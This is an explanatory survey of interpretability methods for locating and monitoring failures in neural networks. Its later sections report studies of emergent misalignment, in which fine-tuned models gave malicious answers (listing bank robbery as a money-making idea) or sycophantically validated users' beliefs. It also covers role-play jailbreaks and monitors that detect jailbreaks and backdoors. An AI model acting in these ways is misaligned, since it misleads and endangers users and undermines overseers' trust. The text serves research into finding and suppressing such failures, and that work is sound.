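An attention head can do different jobs on different inputs, so naming it after its role in one task may be misleading. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses interpretable features as the nodes in a circuit instead of heads or neurons. A researcher can then inspect what each node means and judge whether it should matter for the task.

In SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues, a person looks through the features that contribute to a classifier's decisions and ablates the ones that are irrelevant to the task, which makes the classifier generalise better. They also discovered thousands of circuits automatically, for behaviours that no human had chosen. But the circuits can be hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that explaining a behaviour with them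 takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how latents affect one another on a single prompt. Direct connections between latents are hard to calculate because the MLPs between them are nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs and its latents predict their outputs. In a test limited to next tokens that an 18-layer language model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement model chose the same token as the original on 50% of prompts.

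Errors in the replacement model accumulate from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They calculate the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the MLP's true output at each layer and token, and add it back as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the model's output matches the original exactly, so the match does not show that the two models work the same way.

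The attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of an edge from node s to node t is:

edge strength = activation of s × weight from s to t

If attention and normalisation are held fixed, a latent's incoming edges add up to its raw reading before the threshold. Suppose a latent has a raw reading of 3, with 2 coming from one earlier latent, 0.4 from another and 0.6 from an error node. The error node's fifth of the reading is unexplained, and an investigator can't trace it further because error nodes have no incoming edges.

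Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar latents by hand.

One graph describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents compute the last digit, 5, while others estimate the approximate size of the answer, and together they produce 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of latents for a final digit of 6. The model answered 98, changing only the last digit. This supports the existence of separate paths, but the experiment doesn't fully explain the arithmetic. Adding 9 to itself would account for the 8, but when the researchers instead reversed the latents for a final 9, the model answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92.

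Across many prompts, a latent's calculated influence on another latent had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Changes to the activations had similar effects one layer later in the corrected and original models, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. These effects diverged in later layers, which makes long chains of reasoning in a graph less reliable than single steps.

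Some of the mismatch comes from the transcoder's design. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder graph merged them into latents at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen each other. If the original model contains the same loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

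Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph also leaves out why the model attended to a token, even when it includes the information that moved from that token. Asked to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model wrote "DAG", but "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, where their method can't detect its influence.

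Anthropic has released tools for making attribution graphs, along with examples from the open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### Dividing the representation into subspaces

Feature circuits change from prompt to prompt because different features are active. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for larger units, called subspaces, that stay the same across prompts. A subspace is a set of directions, such as a plane within a three-dimensional space. Ideally, each subspace would work like a variable in a computer program. For example, one might always contain the previous token, whichever token that is.

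Huang and Hahn's method relies on some features being mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". They argue that a network can store such features in overlapping directions without much interference, but features that often occur together need directions closer to right angles. Each group of mutually exclusive features should therefore have its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

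Suppose f1, f2 and f3 are mutually exclusive and lie in a plane as before, and a third dimension contains two more features, one pointing up and one down. Each activation combines one feature from the plane with one from the third dimension. If an analyst separates the plane from the third dimension, the points in the plane lie along three lines, and each has close neighbours. If the analyst divides the space differently, the two groups mix, so the points spread out and nearest neighbours are farther apart.

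Huang and Hahn turn this into a training objective, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). They multiply each activation h by a matrix R and divide the resulting coordinates into blocks, one for each subspace:

ĥ = R·h, where R only rotates or reflects the space

Training adjusts R to reduce the average distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. R can't reduce this distance by shrinking the data, since it can only rotate or reflect it, which preserves lengths. The method also measures the mutual information between blocks, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. If two blocks share too much information, the method merges them and continues training.

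In a test with 40 artificial features in 12 dimensions, divided into two groups of 20, NDM separated the groups almost perfectly into two blocks of six dimensions. By design, at most one feature per group was active at once, so the data fitted the method's assumption exactly.

The tests on GPT-2 small used five pieces of information from published circuits, four from the indirect object circuit and one from the circuit for comparing years. Each test patched one subspace at a time with its value from a prompt where that information was different. If the information is in a single subspace, only that subspace should have a large effect when patched. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the effects are. It is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one has nearly all the effect. The averages cover the five tests, with and without adjustments for the subspaces' size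 and variance.

| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two arrangements | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. But they chose NDM's settings based on performance on these same tests, so 0.71 is probably too optimistic for a new behaviour. Individual results also varied, and the coefficient for the subject's position at layer 8 was only 0.38 after adjusting for variance.

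They also tried NDM on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose circuits have not been published in comparable detail. They gave the model a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete the same sentence. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training, and on prompts like this it copied about 60% of the time. Patching one subspace with activations from prompts about an invented person made the model copy every time, so that subspace seems to carry the recalled knowledge. Patching another subspace affected only the copying.

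Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning. The method starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it may also miss variables that need only a few dimensions, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative.

### Training networks with sparse weights

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be less tangled. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

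The researchers trained the models on Python code and looked for the circuits that perform 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron in an early layer detects the opening mark and another identifies its type. A later attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

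Another circuit, which chooses between one and two closing brackets, led the researchers to a fault. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should fail to close long nested lists properly. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

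The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way. Instead, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call these results preliminary.

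*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have interpretable roles, while most weights in ordinary models do not.

### Decomposing parameters instead of activations

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations, without changing the network. It expresses a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents, each of which should perform a small part of the network's computation. Unlike an SAE's latents, subcomponents describe operations the network can apply to an activation.

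*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators, introduces a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD is trained to find subcomponents such that the network needs only a small fraction of them for any given input. Removing the others should leave the network's behaviour unchanged, even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove.

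The adversary matters because errors can cancel. Suppose two supposedly unnecessary subcomponents add 5 and −5 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. An adversary would find that removing only one changes the output, and training would then have to correct the decomposition. This is stricter than the usual test of faithfulness, which replaces everything outside a circuit at once. The paper also traces interactions between subcomponents on particular inputs, which gives another kind of circuit, but it leaves much of how networks use their parameters unexplained.

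### Beyond the original prompts

A circuit describes one behaviour on one set of prompts, and small changes to the prompts can expose mechanisms outside it. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of Mary by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives her something. The circuit works by detecting repetition, so the second mention should disrupt it. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of the originals. An extra mention of John did not worsen performance, which suggests that the added sentence itself was not the problem. The circuit was useful for predicting this weakness but did not fully explain it, because the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" in the new sentences, which the original analysis did not cover.

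Results may not transfer between models either. In GPT-2 medium, a small set of heads also affects the choice of name directly, but some of them attend to neither name.

Calculating connections from the weights alone avoids depending on prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for latents by taking the dot product of one latent's decoder directions with another's encoder direction. Because so many latents share the residual stream, even two that are never active together can appear strongly connected. Emphasizing pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but the results then depended heavily on the text used to measure activity.

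Sparse weights make the problem easier for simple behaviours. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could understand this circuit without prompts designed for the task. The bracket circuit has six main channels with 283 connections, plus less important components with another 1,217. They expect it would be difficult to trace without such prompts.

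## Locating the cause of a failure

A partition can help locate the cause of a failure only if at least one of its units differs between failing and passing runs, and changing that unit changes the failure. Recorded activations are enough to check the first condition, but checking the second requires an experiment on the network.

A unit can be active in every failing run without causing the failure. For example, if every failing prompt happens to mention keys, a unit that represents keys will be active in all of those runs, whether or not it contributes to the error.

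### Suspicion scores from software testing

To find a faulty line in an ordinary program, programmers can run many tests, record which lines each test executes, and look for lines that failing tests execute more often than passing ones. This is called spectrum-based fault localisation. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied it to neural networks, with neurons in place of lines of code.

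A neuron counts as active in a run if its value is above a chosen threshold. DeepFault records four counts for each neuron in the hidden layers:

- af, the failing runs in which the neuron is active
- nf, the failing runs in which it is inactive
- as, the passing runs in which it is active
- ns, the passing runs in which it is inactive

Three formulas from software testing turn these counts into a suspicion score:

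Tarantula = [af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + as / (as + ns)]

Ochiai = af / √((af + nf)·(af + as))

D* = af³ / (as + nf)

Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active in failing runs with how often it is active in passing ones. Ochiai combines the share of failures in which the neuron is active with the share of its active runs that fail. D* gives extra weight to neurons that are active in many failures, using an adjustable exponent that Eniser and colleagues set to 3.

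Suppose there are 100 failing runs and 900 passing ones:

| Neuron | Active in failing runs | Active in passing runs | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 7,290 |
| B | 95 | 800 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1,065 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 100 |

Neuron A's Ochiai score is 90 / √(100 × 180), or 0.67, and neuron B's is 95 / √(100 × 895), or 0.32. B is active in more failures than A, but it is also active in most of the passing runs, so all three formulas rank it below A. Neuron C is active in a fifth of the failures and no passing runs. Tarantula ranks it first, Ochiai second and D* last.

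Eniser and colleagues tested the scores on small image classifiers, some for handwritten digits and some for photographs. They selected the most suspicious neurons, then slightly altered correctly classified images to raise those neurons' values. With ten suspicious neurons in one digit classifier, accuracy on the altered images was 13% for each of the three formulas, compared with 87% for neurons chosen at random. On the photograph classifiers, Tarantula and Ochiai also did better than random selection, but D* did not.

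These results show that raising the suspicious neurons' activations can produce errors, but not that these neurons caused the original errors. Testing that would require lowering their activations on images the classifier had misclassified. The classifiers also had no planted fault, so there was no known cause to check the ranking against.

### From neurons to paths

A fault in one neuron can affect later neurons, which may then look suspicious too. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) therefore looks for paths of suspicious neurons through successive layers.

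Hashemifar and colleagues first narrow the search with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the network's output score among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 4 and receives 6 from one earlier neuron and 2 from another, their relevances are 3 and 1. In each layer, they keep the smallest group of neurons whose total relevance exceeds 70% of the output score. They calculate suspicion scores for these neurons only and link the most suspicious ones into a path.

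Their test also uses altered images. The researchers alter each image to activate the path one layer at a time, keeping the earlier layers active, and count how often the network then misclassifies the image. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, but only 60.61% when they activated the whole path in a single stage. The result therefore depends heavily on how they alter the images, and it is weak evidence that paths locate faults better than single neurons do.

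Hashemifar and colleagues also point out that a misclassification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because no trained network is right every time. A failed test in ordinary software shows that something in the code is wrong, but a network can misclassify an input even when no part of it is faulty.

### Latent attribution

Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they calculate, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses pairs of such answers to find the SAE latents behind the bad ones.

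Take one token of the prompt and its activation a at a middle layer. Let d be a latent's decoder direction and ā the average activation over a large set of prompts. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the completion a low probability. Mean ablation replaces the activation's component along d with its average value, and the latent's effect is the change in loss:

ΔL = L(with a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(with a·d unchanged)

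If ΔL is positive, the ablation made the completion less likely, so the latent was helping to produce it.

Measuring ΔL takes a separate run of the model for each latent, and the researchers typically use an SAE with two million latents. They estimate it instead with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current activation. The change is then the slope multiplied by the distance moved. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a:

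ΔL ≈ δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The gradient has to be calculated only once per completion, after which each latent needs just a few dot products.

Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a latent's direction d, the average component is 1, and the slope g·d is −0.2. The attribution δ is then −(−0.2) × (3 − 1) = 0.4. A second latent has a steeper slope of −1, but its component equals its average, so its attribution is 0. Ranking by gradient alone would put the second latent first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient identifies latents that could produce a completion, which is useful for steering, while attribution estimates which latents did produce it.

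They average δ over the prompt's tokens for a completion C that shows the bad behaviour. They do the same for a completion C′ of the same prompt that does not, and subtract:

Δ-attribution = mean δ for C − mean δ for C′

The subtraction reduces the influence of anything the two completions share. Averaging the difference over many prompts and pairs then makes the result depend less on any particular prompt.

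The prompt's activations are identical for both completions, so the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients. A suspicion score would be useless on these tokens because every neuron is equally active in the failing and passing runs. But attribution calculated this way leaves out anything that first appears while the model is writing its answer.

The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the probability of the completion is a sigmoid of the component along d. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If ablation moves the component from 3 to −3, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and the loss rises by 3.0. But the curve is so flat at 3 that the straight-line estimate of the rise is only 0.28. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention LRP and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path to the baseline,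 as possible refinements.

They also simplify by ignoring the SAE's encoder and using the activation's component along d, whether or not the latent is active. In the two-dimensional layer with three features, 2·f2 has a component of −1 along f1, although f1 is absent. A latent can therefore receive some attribution that belongs to another feature when their directions overlap.

### Two failures with one latent in common

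In the first of two case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing examined a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also become malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and selected the 100 latents with the highest Δ-attribution. According to the logit lens, many of these latents promote words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

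The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, the researchers used 148 pairs and again selected 100 latents.

They then steered with each latent separately, subtracting it from the failing model and adding it to a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. For comparison, they selected another 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. In both case studies, more of the attribution latents could change the behaviour in each direction, and their average effect was larger. Selecting by attribution requires only the failing model, whereas comparing activations also requires a similar model that doesn't fail.

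The same latent had the highest Δ-attribution in both studies. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent tested. It is called the "provocative" latent because it promotes words such as "screaming" and "unacceptable" and is most active on heated political writing.

The two failures may share an internal cause, which would be useful to know because the behaviours look so different from outside. Alternatively, an extreme tone may make many kinds of bad answer more likely. Suppressing the latent might then reduce both failures, but it could also make the model worse at writing a fiery speech on request.

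### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The method of selecting latents by activation difference comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers, with each set covering a single field, such as insecure code or incorrect advice on car maintenance. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

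The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

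The most effective was latent #10, called the "toxic persona" latent. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training by having it play a character. Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or fiction.

Each latent's number is its rank by increase in activation. The final list included #340 and #573 but none of the top nine. This ranking was a good way to reduce two million candidates to a thousand, but it did not show which of them controlled the behaviour.

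Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. When the researchers rewarded reasoning models for incorrect answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which fits this explanation.

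However, no single latent accounts for the whole failure. Adding the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. Adding a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixtures.

The toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer who already knew about this latent could have tracked it during training and noticed the problem earlier.

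Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They knew what the failure was, had prompts that produced it and could grade the answers automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief, so little else had changed in the model. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them from their descriptions.

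Emergent misalignment also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who reproduced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers can therefore study the effect with modest computing power, though reproducing the behaviour does not confirm that the same latents control it.

### The GPT-2 failure audit

A latent that looks like a likely cause of a failure can turn out to have no measurable effect. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that distinguish failing from passing runs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. In this task, the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the prompt. The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts.

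Of the 24,576 latents at layer 8, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The average activation of the top latent, number 17,491, differed by 2.93 standard deviations. It was active in 42 of the 61 failing runs and only 3 of the 239 passing ones, which gives a Tarantula score of 0.98 and an Ochiai score of 0.80. Its automatic description refers to cryptographic keys.

The pattern came from one of the eight objects used in the prompts. The latent was active almost only when the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%), but on only 7.5% of the others. At first, Moghadasi and Ghaderi thought the word was activating the wrong concept, which interfered with the choice of name.

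They tested this explanation in three ways:

- They ablated the latent on the 45 prompts. Accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have risen if the latent was causing the failures.
- They trained classifiers to predict failure. The AUROC was 0.839 with the top latent alone, 0.927 with the top 100 latents and 0.929 with the original activations, so the SAE made the signal easier to name but did not improve the prediction.
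- They generated five sets of prompts with different random seeds. The failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but latent 17,491 ranked first in only one set.

The evidence therefore establishes the word's effect but not the explanation based on the latent. The failure may already have been caused by layer 8, with the latent only recording that the prompt mentioned keys. The cause could also be spread over several latents, in which case ablating one would not be enough. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not rule out either possibility.

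Another possible cause is the scoring rule, which counted a run as a failure if the first word was anything other than the correct name. After "gave the keys to", GPT-2 small might write "the", as in "the car". This would be a reasonable continuation, and the circuit for choosing between the two names could be working normally. Reading the failed outputs first would take less work than looking inside the network.

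Without the 45 prompts about keys, only five latents differed significantly between failing and passing runs. Most of the apparent evidence came from one unusual word, so an engineer should check whether the failing inputs share an obvious property before looking for an internal cause.

### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Most real failures do not come in neat sets of near-identical prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, therefore tried to explain individual errors on four standard benchmarks, mostly by small Qwen3 models. For each error, they asked why the model preferred the wrong token to a correct one:

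Δℓ = score of the wrong token − score of the correct token

They used a version of LRP to divide this difference among the input tokens and among the activations at each layer. Positive relevance favours the wrong token and negative relevance favours the correct one. A heatmap shows the relevance of each input token, and an attribution graph shows how relevance passes from layer to layer. The graph's nodes are whole activations, so it can show where a preference developed but not which feature was responsible.

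The method needs a single token at which the answer first went wrong. Four language models proposed this token and people checked their proposals. Replacing it with the correct token had to put the model back on course, and Δℓ had to be greater than 1. Most failures did not qualify:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Failures suitable for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
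| GAIA2 | Multi-step agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 200 of the 926 failures were suitable. The rest include cases where errors may have built up over several steps, which a method based on one token cannot describe.

Among the suitable cases, heatmaps alone revealed a pattern for most failures on every benchmark except MATH. In one IFEval prompt, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance, so it did not make the mistake less likely, whereas it had clear negative relevance in the larger Qwen3-4B.

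The heatmap alone was not always enough to locate the cause of a failure. One prompt told the model to repeat a request and then give its answer. After repeating the request, the model should have opened its answer with a pair of angle brackets, but it wrote "First", the next word of the instructions. In the graph, support for the brackets overtook support for "First" at layer 16, but further contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 reversed the result. An engineer could use this to choose which layers to ablate.

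For many MATH errors, neither the heatmap nor the graph revealed the cause. In one case, the model wrote 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.40, but the correct value begins with 1.41. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such a mistake may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons. The graph's nodes are too coarse for that because each one combines everything a layer represents at a token.

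The most common pattern in all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant input tokens. This partly restates the failure, because if the wrong token has the higher score, the evidence for the correct one must have been too weak. A stronger result is that masking an average of about two of the most relevant input tokens was enough to change the model's choice. This confirms that the heatmaps identify words that affect the error, which can help someone rewrite the prompt, but they do not identify the part of the network that handles those words badly.

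### From steering to cause

OpenAI's studies rely on steering to show that their latents matter. Steering doesn't prove that a unit caused the original failure, even if adding the unit produces a failure and subtracting it prevents one.

Steering a feature can produce or prevent a failure even when that feature didn't cause the original one. Suppose a model fails whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two features. In a failing run, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, so x₁ caused the failure. In a passing run, both are 0. Adding 2 to x₂ still makes the passing run fail, and subtracting 2 from x₂ makes the failing run pass. Ablation gives the right answer here, because setting x₂ to zero in the failing run changes nothing and setting x₁ to zero prevents the failure.

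OpenAI's latents are better candidates for the cause than x₂, because the researchers chose them for their increased activation or high attribution before steering with them. But the researchers adjusted the steering strength to get a large effect without too much incoherence, which may push a latent well outside its usual range. A more direct test is to return a latent to its level before fine-tuning and measure how much of the misalignment remains.

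Ablation can also miss a cause when another is enough to produce the failure. If x₁ and x₂ are both 2 in the failing run, removing either one leaves the sum at 2 and the model still fails. Similarly, removing all the Name Movers in the indirect object circuit barely affected the output because backup heads compensated. Latent 17,491 could therefore still be one of several causes of the failures with "the keys", even though ablating it did not help.

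Some units can repair a failure because they normally protect against it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one with the largest drop is strongly active where the assistant's reply begins and seems to represent the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

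However, subtracting many of these protective latents from the original model had only a limited effect. For example, a model might fail when x₁ − x₃ is greater than 1. Raising x₃ can then stop a failure, but lowering x₃ to zero causes no failure if x₁ is also zero. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona latents drive misalignment while the assistant latents suppress it, a difference that would not have shown up if the latents had been steered in only one direction.

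A repair can also work without undoing the original fault. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, almost as low as after the same amount of training on secure code. At the end of the additional training, however, it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

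## Monitoring a network in operation

Someone has to notice a fault in a running network before debugging it, usually without knowing the correct answer. A monitor therefore has to check every run using little computation.

Engineers build two kinds of monitor. A normal-behaviour monitor learns the range of activations that ordinary runs produce and raises an alarm when a new activation falls outside it. It needs no examples of faults, but an alarm means only that the run is unusual. A hazard detector checks for a hazard its designers specified in advance, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Its alarms point to a specific hazard, but it needs examples of that hazard and can miss others that the designers didn't anticipate.

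*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of "abnormal" behaviour in language models. The detector measures how many neurons are active, and how strongly, in the layers where normal and abnormal prompts differ most. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both then classifies each prompt as normal or abnormal. Its average accuracy was 97.43% for jailbreaks, 91.96% for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and 82.69% for hallucinations. Although it is described as detecting "abnormal" behaviour, it is a hazard detector because it learned from examples of each problem. These figures therefore don't show how it would respond to a new kind of fault.

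### Activation-pattern monitors

An early normal-behaviour monitor used the on/off patterns of ReLU neurons, which divide activation space into regions. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, wanted to know whether an image classifier's decision resembled anything in its training. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished classifier again.
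2. For each class, store the on/off patterns of the images that the classifier labelled correctly, using a layer near the output.
3. Enlarge each set by adding every pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a stored one.
4. In operation, look up the set for the predicted class and give a warning if the new pattern is not in it.

In the two-dimensional layer with three features, 2·f2 has the pattern 010 and f1 + f2 has the pattern 110. Suppose every training image of some class has the pattern 010. With γ = 0, f1 + f2 triggers a warning. With γ = 1, the set also contains 110, 000 and 011, so the monitor accepts f1 + f2.

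The enlargement is necessary because a new image rarely matches a stored pattern exactly, but the set of patterns grows quickly with γ. In a layer of 40 neurons, γ = 2 turns one stored pattern into 821.

Cheng and colleagues tested a layer of this size in a handwritten-digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column below follows from that error rate and the two columns before it.

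| γ | Images that trigger a warning | Share of warnings that are errors | Share of errors that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

A larger γ makes each warning more informative but causes the monitor to miss most errors. In a classifier of German traffic signs, the researchers monitored a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer, and only for stop signs. With γ = 0, 32.92% of images triggered a warning, far too many for a classifier that is wrong 3.27% of the time. With γ = 3, 4.58% of images triggered a warning, and 54.54% of those were misclassified.

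Cheng and colleagues emphasise that a warning is always correct in the sense that no correctly classified training image of that class had a similar pattern. The network may still have classified the new image correctly. Even with γ = 2, the digit classifier was right for about two thirds of the images that triggered a warning. Choosing γ also takes a labelled validation set, so the method still relies partly on examples of failure.

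### Quantile markers

On/off patterns ignore how large an activation is. A neuron that jumps from its normal value of 2 to 2 million is "on" both before and after. A flipped bit in a computer's memory can cause this kind of jump.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, monitor the distribution of values in a layer of a convolutional network. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids that show where in the image a pattern occurs. The researchers sum the values in each map, sort the sums, and record 11 quantile markers, which are the minimum, the maximum, and the nine points that divide the sorted list into tenths.

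They then run fault-free images through the network and store the lowest and highest value of each marker. In operation, they compare a marker's new value q with these bounds. If q is at or above the lower bound, the anomaly score is:

score = ½·[1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)]

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means the marker is outside its usual range. If q_max is 10, a marker of 8 scores 0.40 and a marker of 20 scores 0.88. A similar formula covers values below the lower bound.

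A memory fault usually makes a few values very large, which shifts the maximum, while noise or blur in the image changes many values slightly, which shifts the lower and middle markers. Geissler and colleagues train a decision tree on labelled faults to recognise these differences, so their method combines normal ranges with known hazards. An engineer can read the tree's rules, but a rule such as "the maximum in this layer is too high" identifies a type of fault, not a concept that the network represents.

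Across eight combinations of network and dataset, 96.1–97.6% of the detector's alarms were real errors, and it found 98.0–99.4% of errors. For an object detector, using two markers from two layers gave nearly the same results as using all 825 markers from the 75 monitored layers. However, faulty examples outnumbered fault-free ones by about two to one, so a much smaller share of alarms would be real where faults are rare.

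### Distance from stored examples

A third way to describe normal behaviour is to store some normal activations and measure how far a new activation is from them. Exemplar Partitioning already stores suitable activations as exemplars, so a monitor based on it would only need a limit on the distance to the nearest one.

If the exemplars are f1, f2 and f3, a monitor with a distance limit of 0.3 would accept 2·f2, which is at distance 0, and flag f1 + f2, which is at distance 0.5. It would also accept 1,000·f2, because Exemplar Partitioning rescales every activation to length 1. A monitor that uses this distance should therefore check each activation's original length separately, especially since Black and colleagues changed an image classifier's answer by scaling its activations.

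A closely related alarm, the k-nearest-neighbour method (KNN), stores activations from training images and measures a new activation's distance to the nearest ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares KNN with a monitor based on SAE latents, and the results give some idea of how well distance detects out-of-distribution inputs. These inputs differ from the training data, either because they show something new or because the image itself has changed, for example through corruption.

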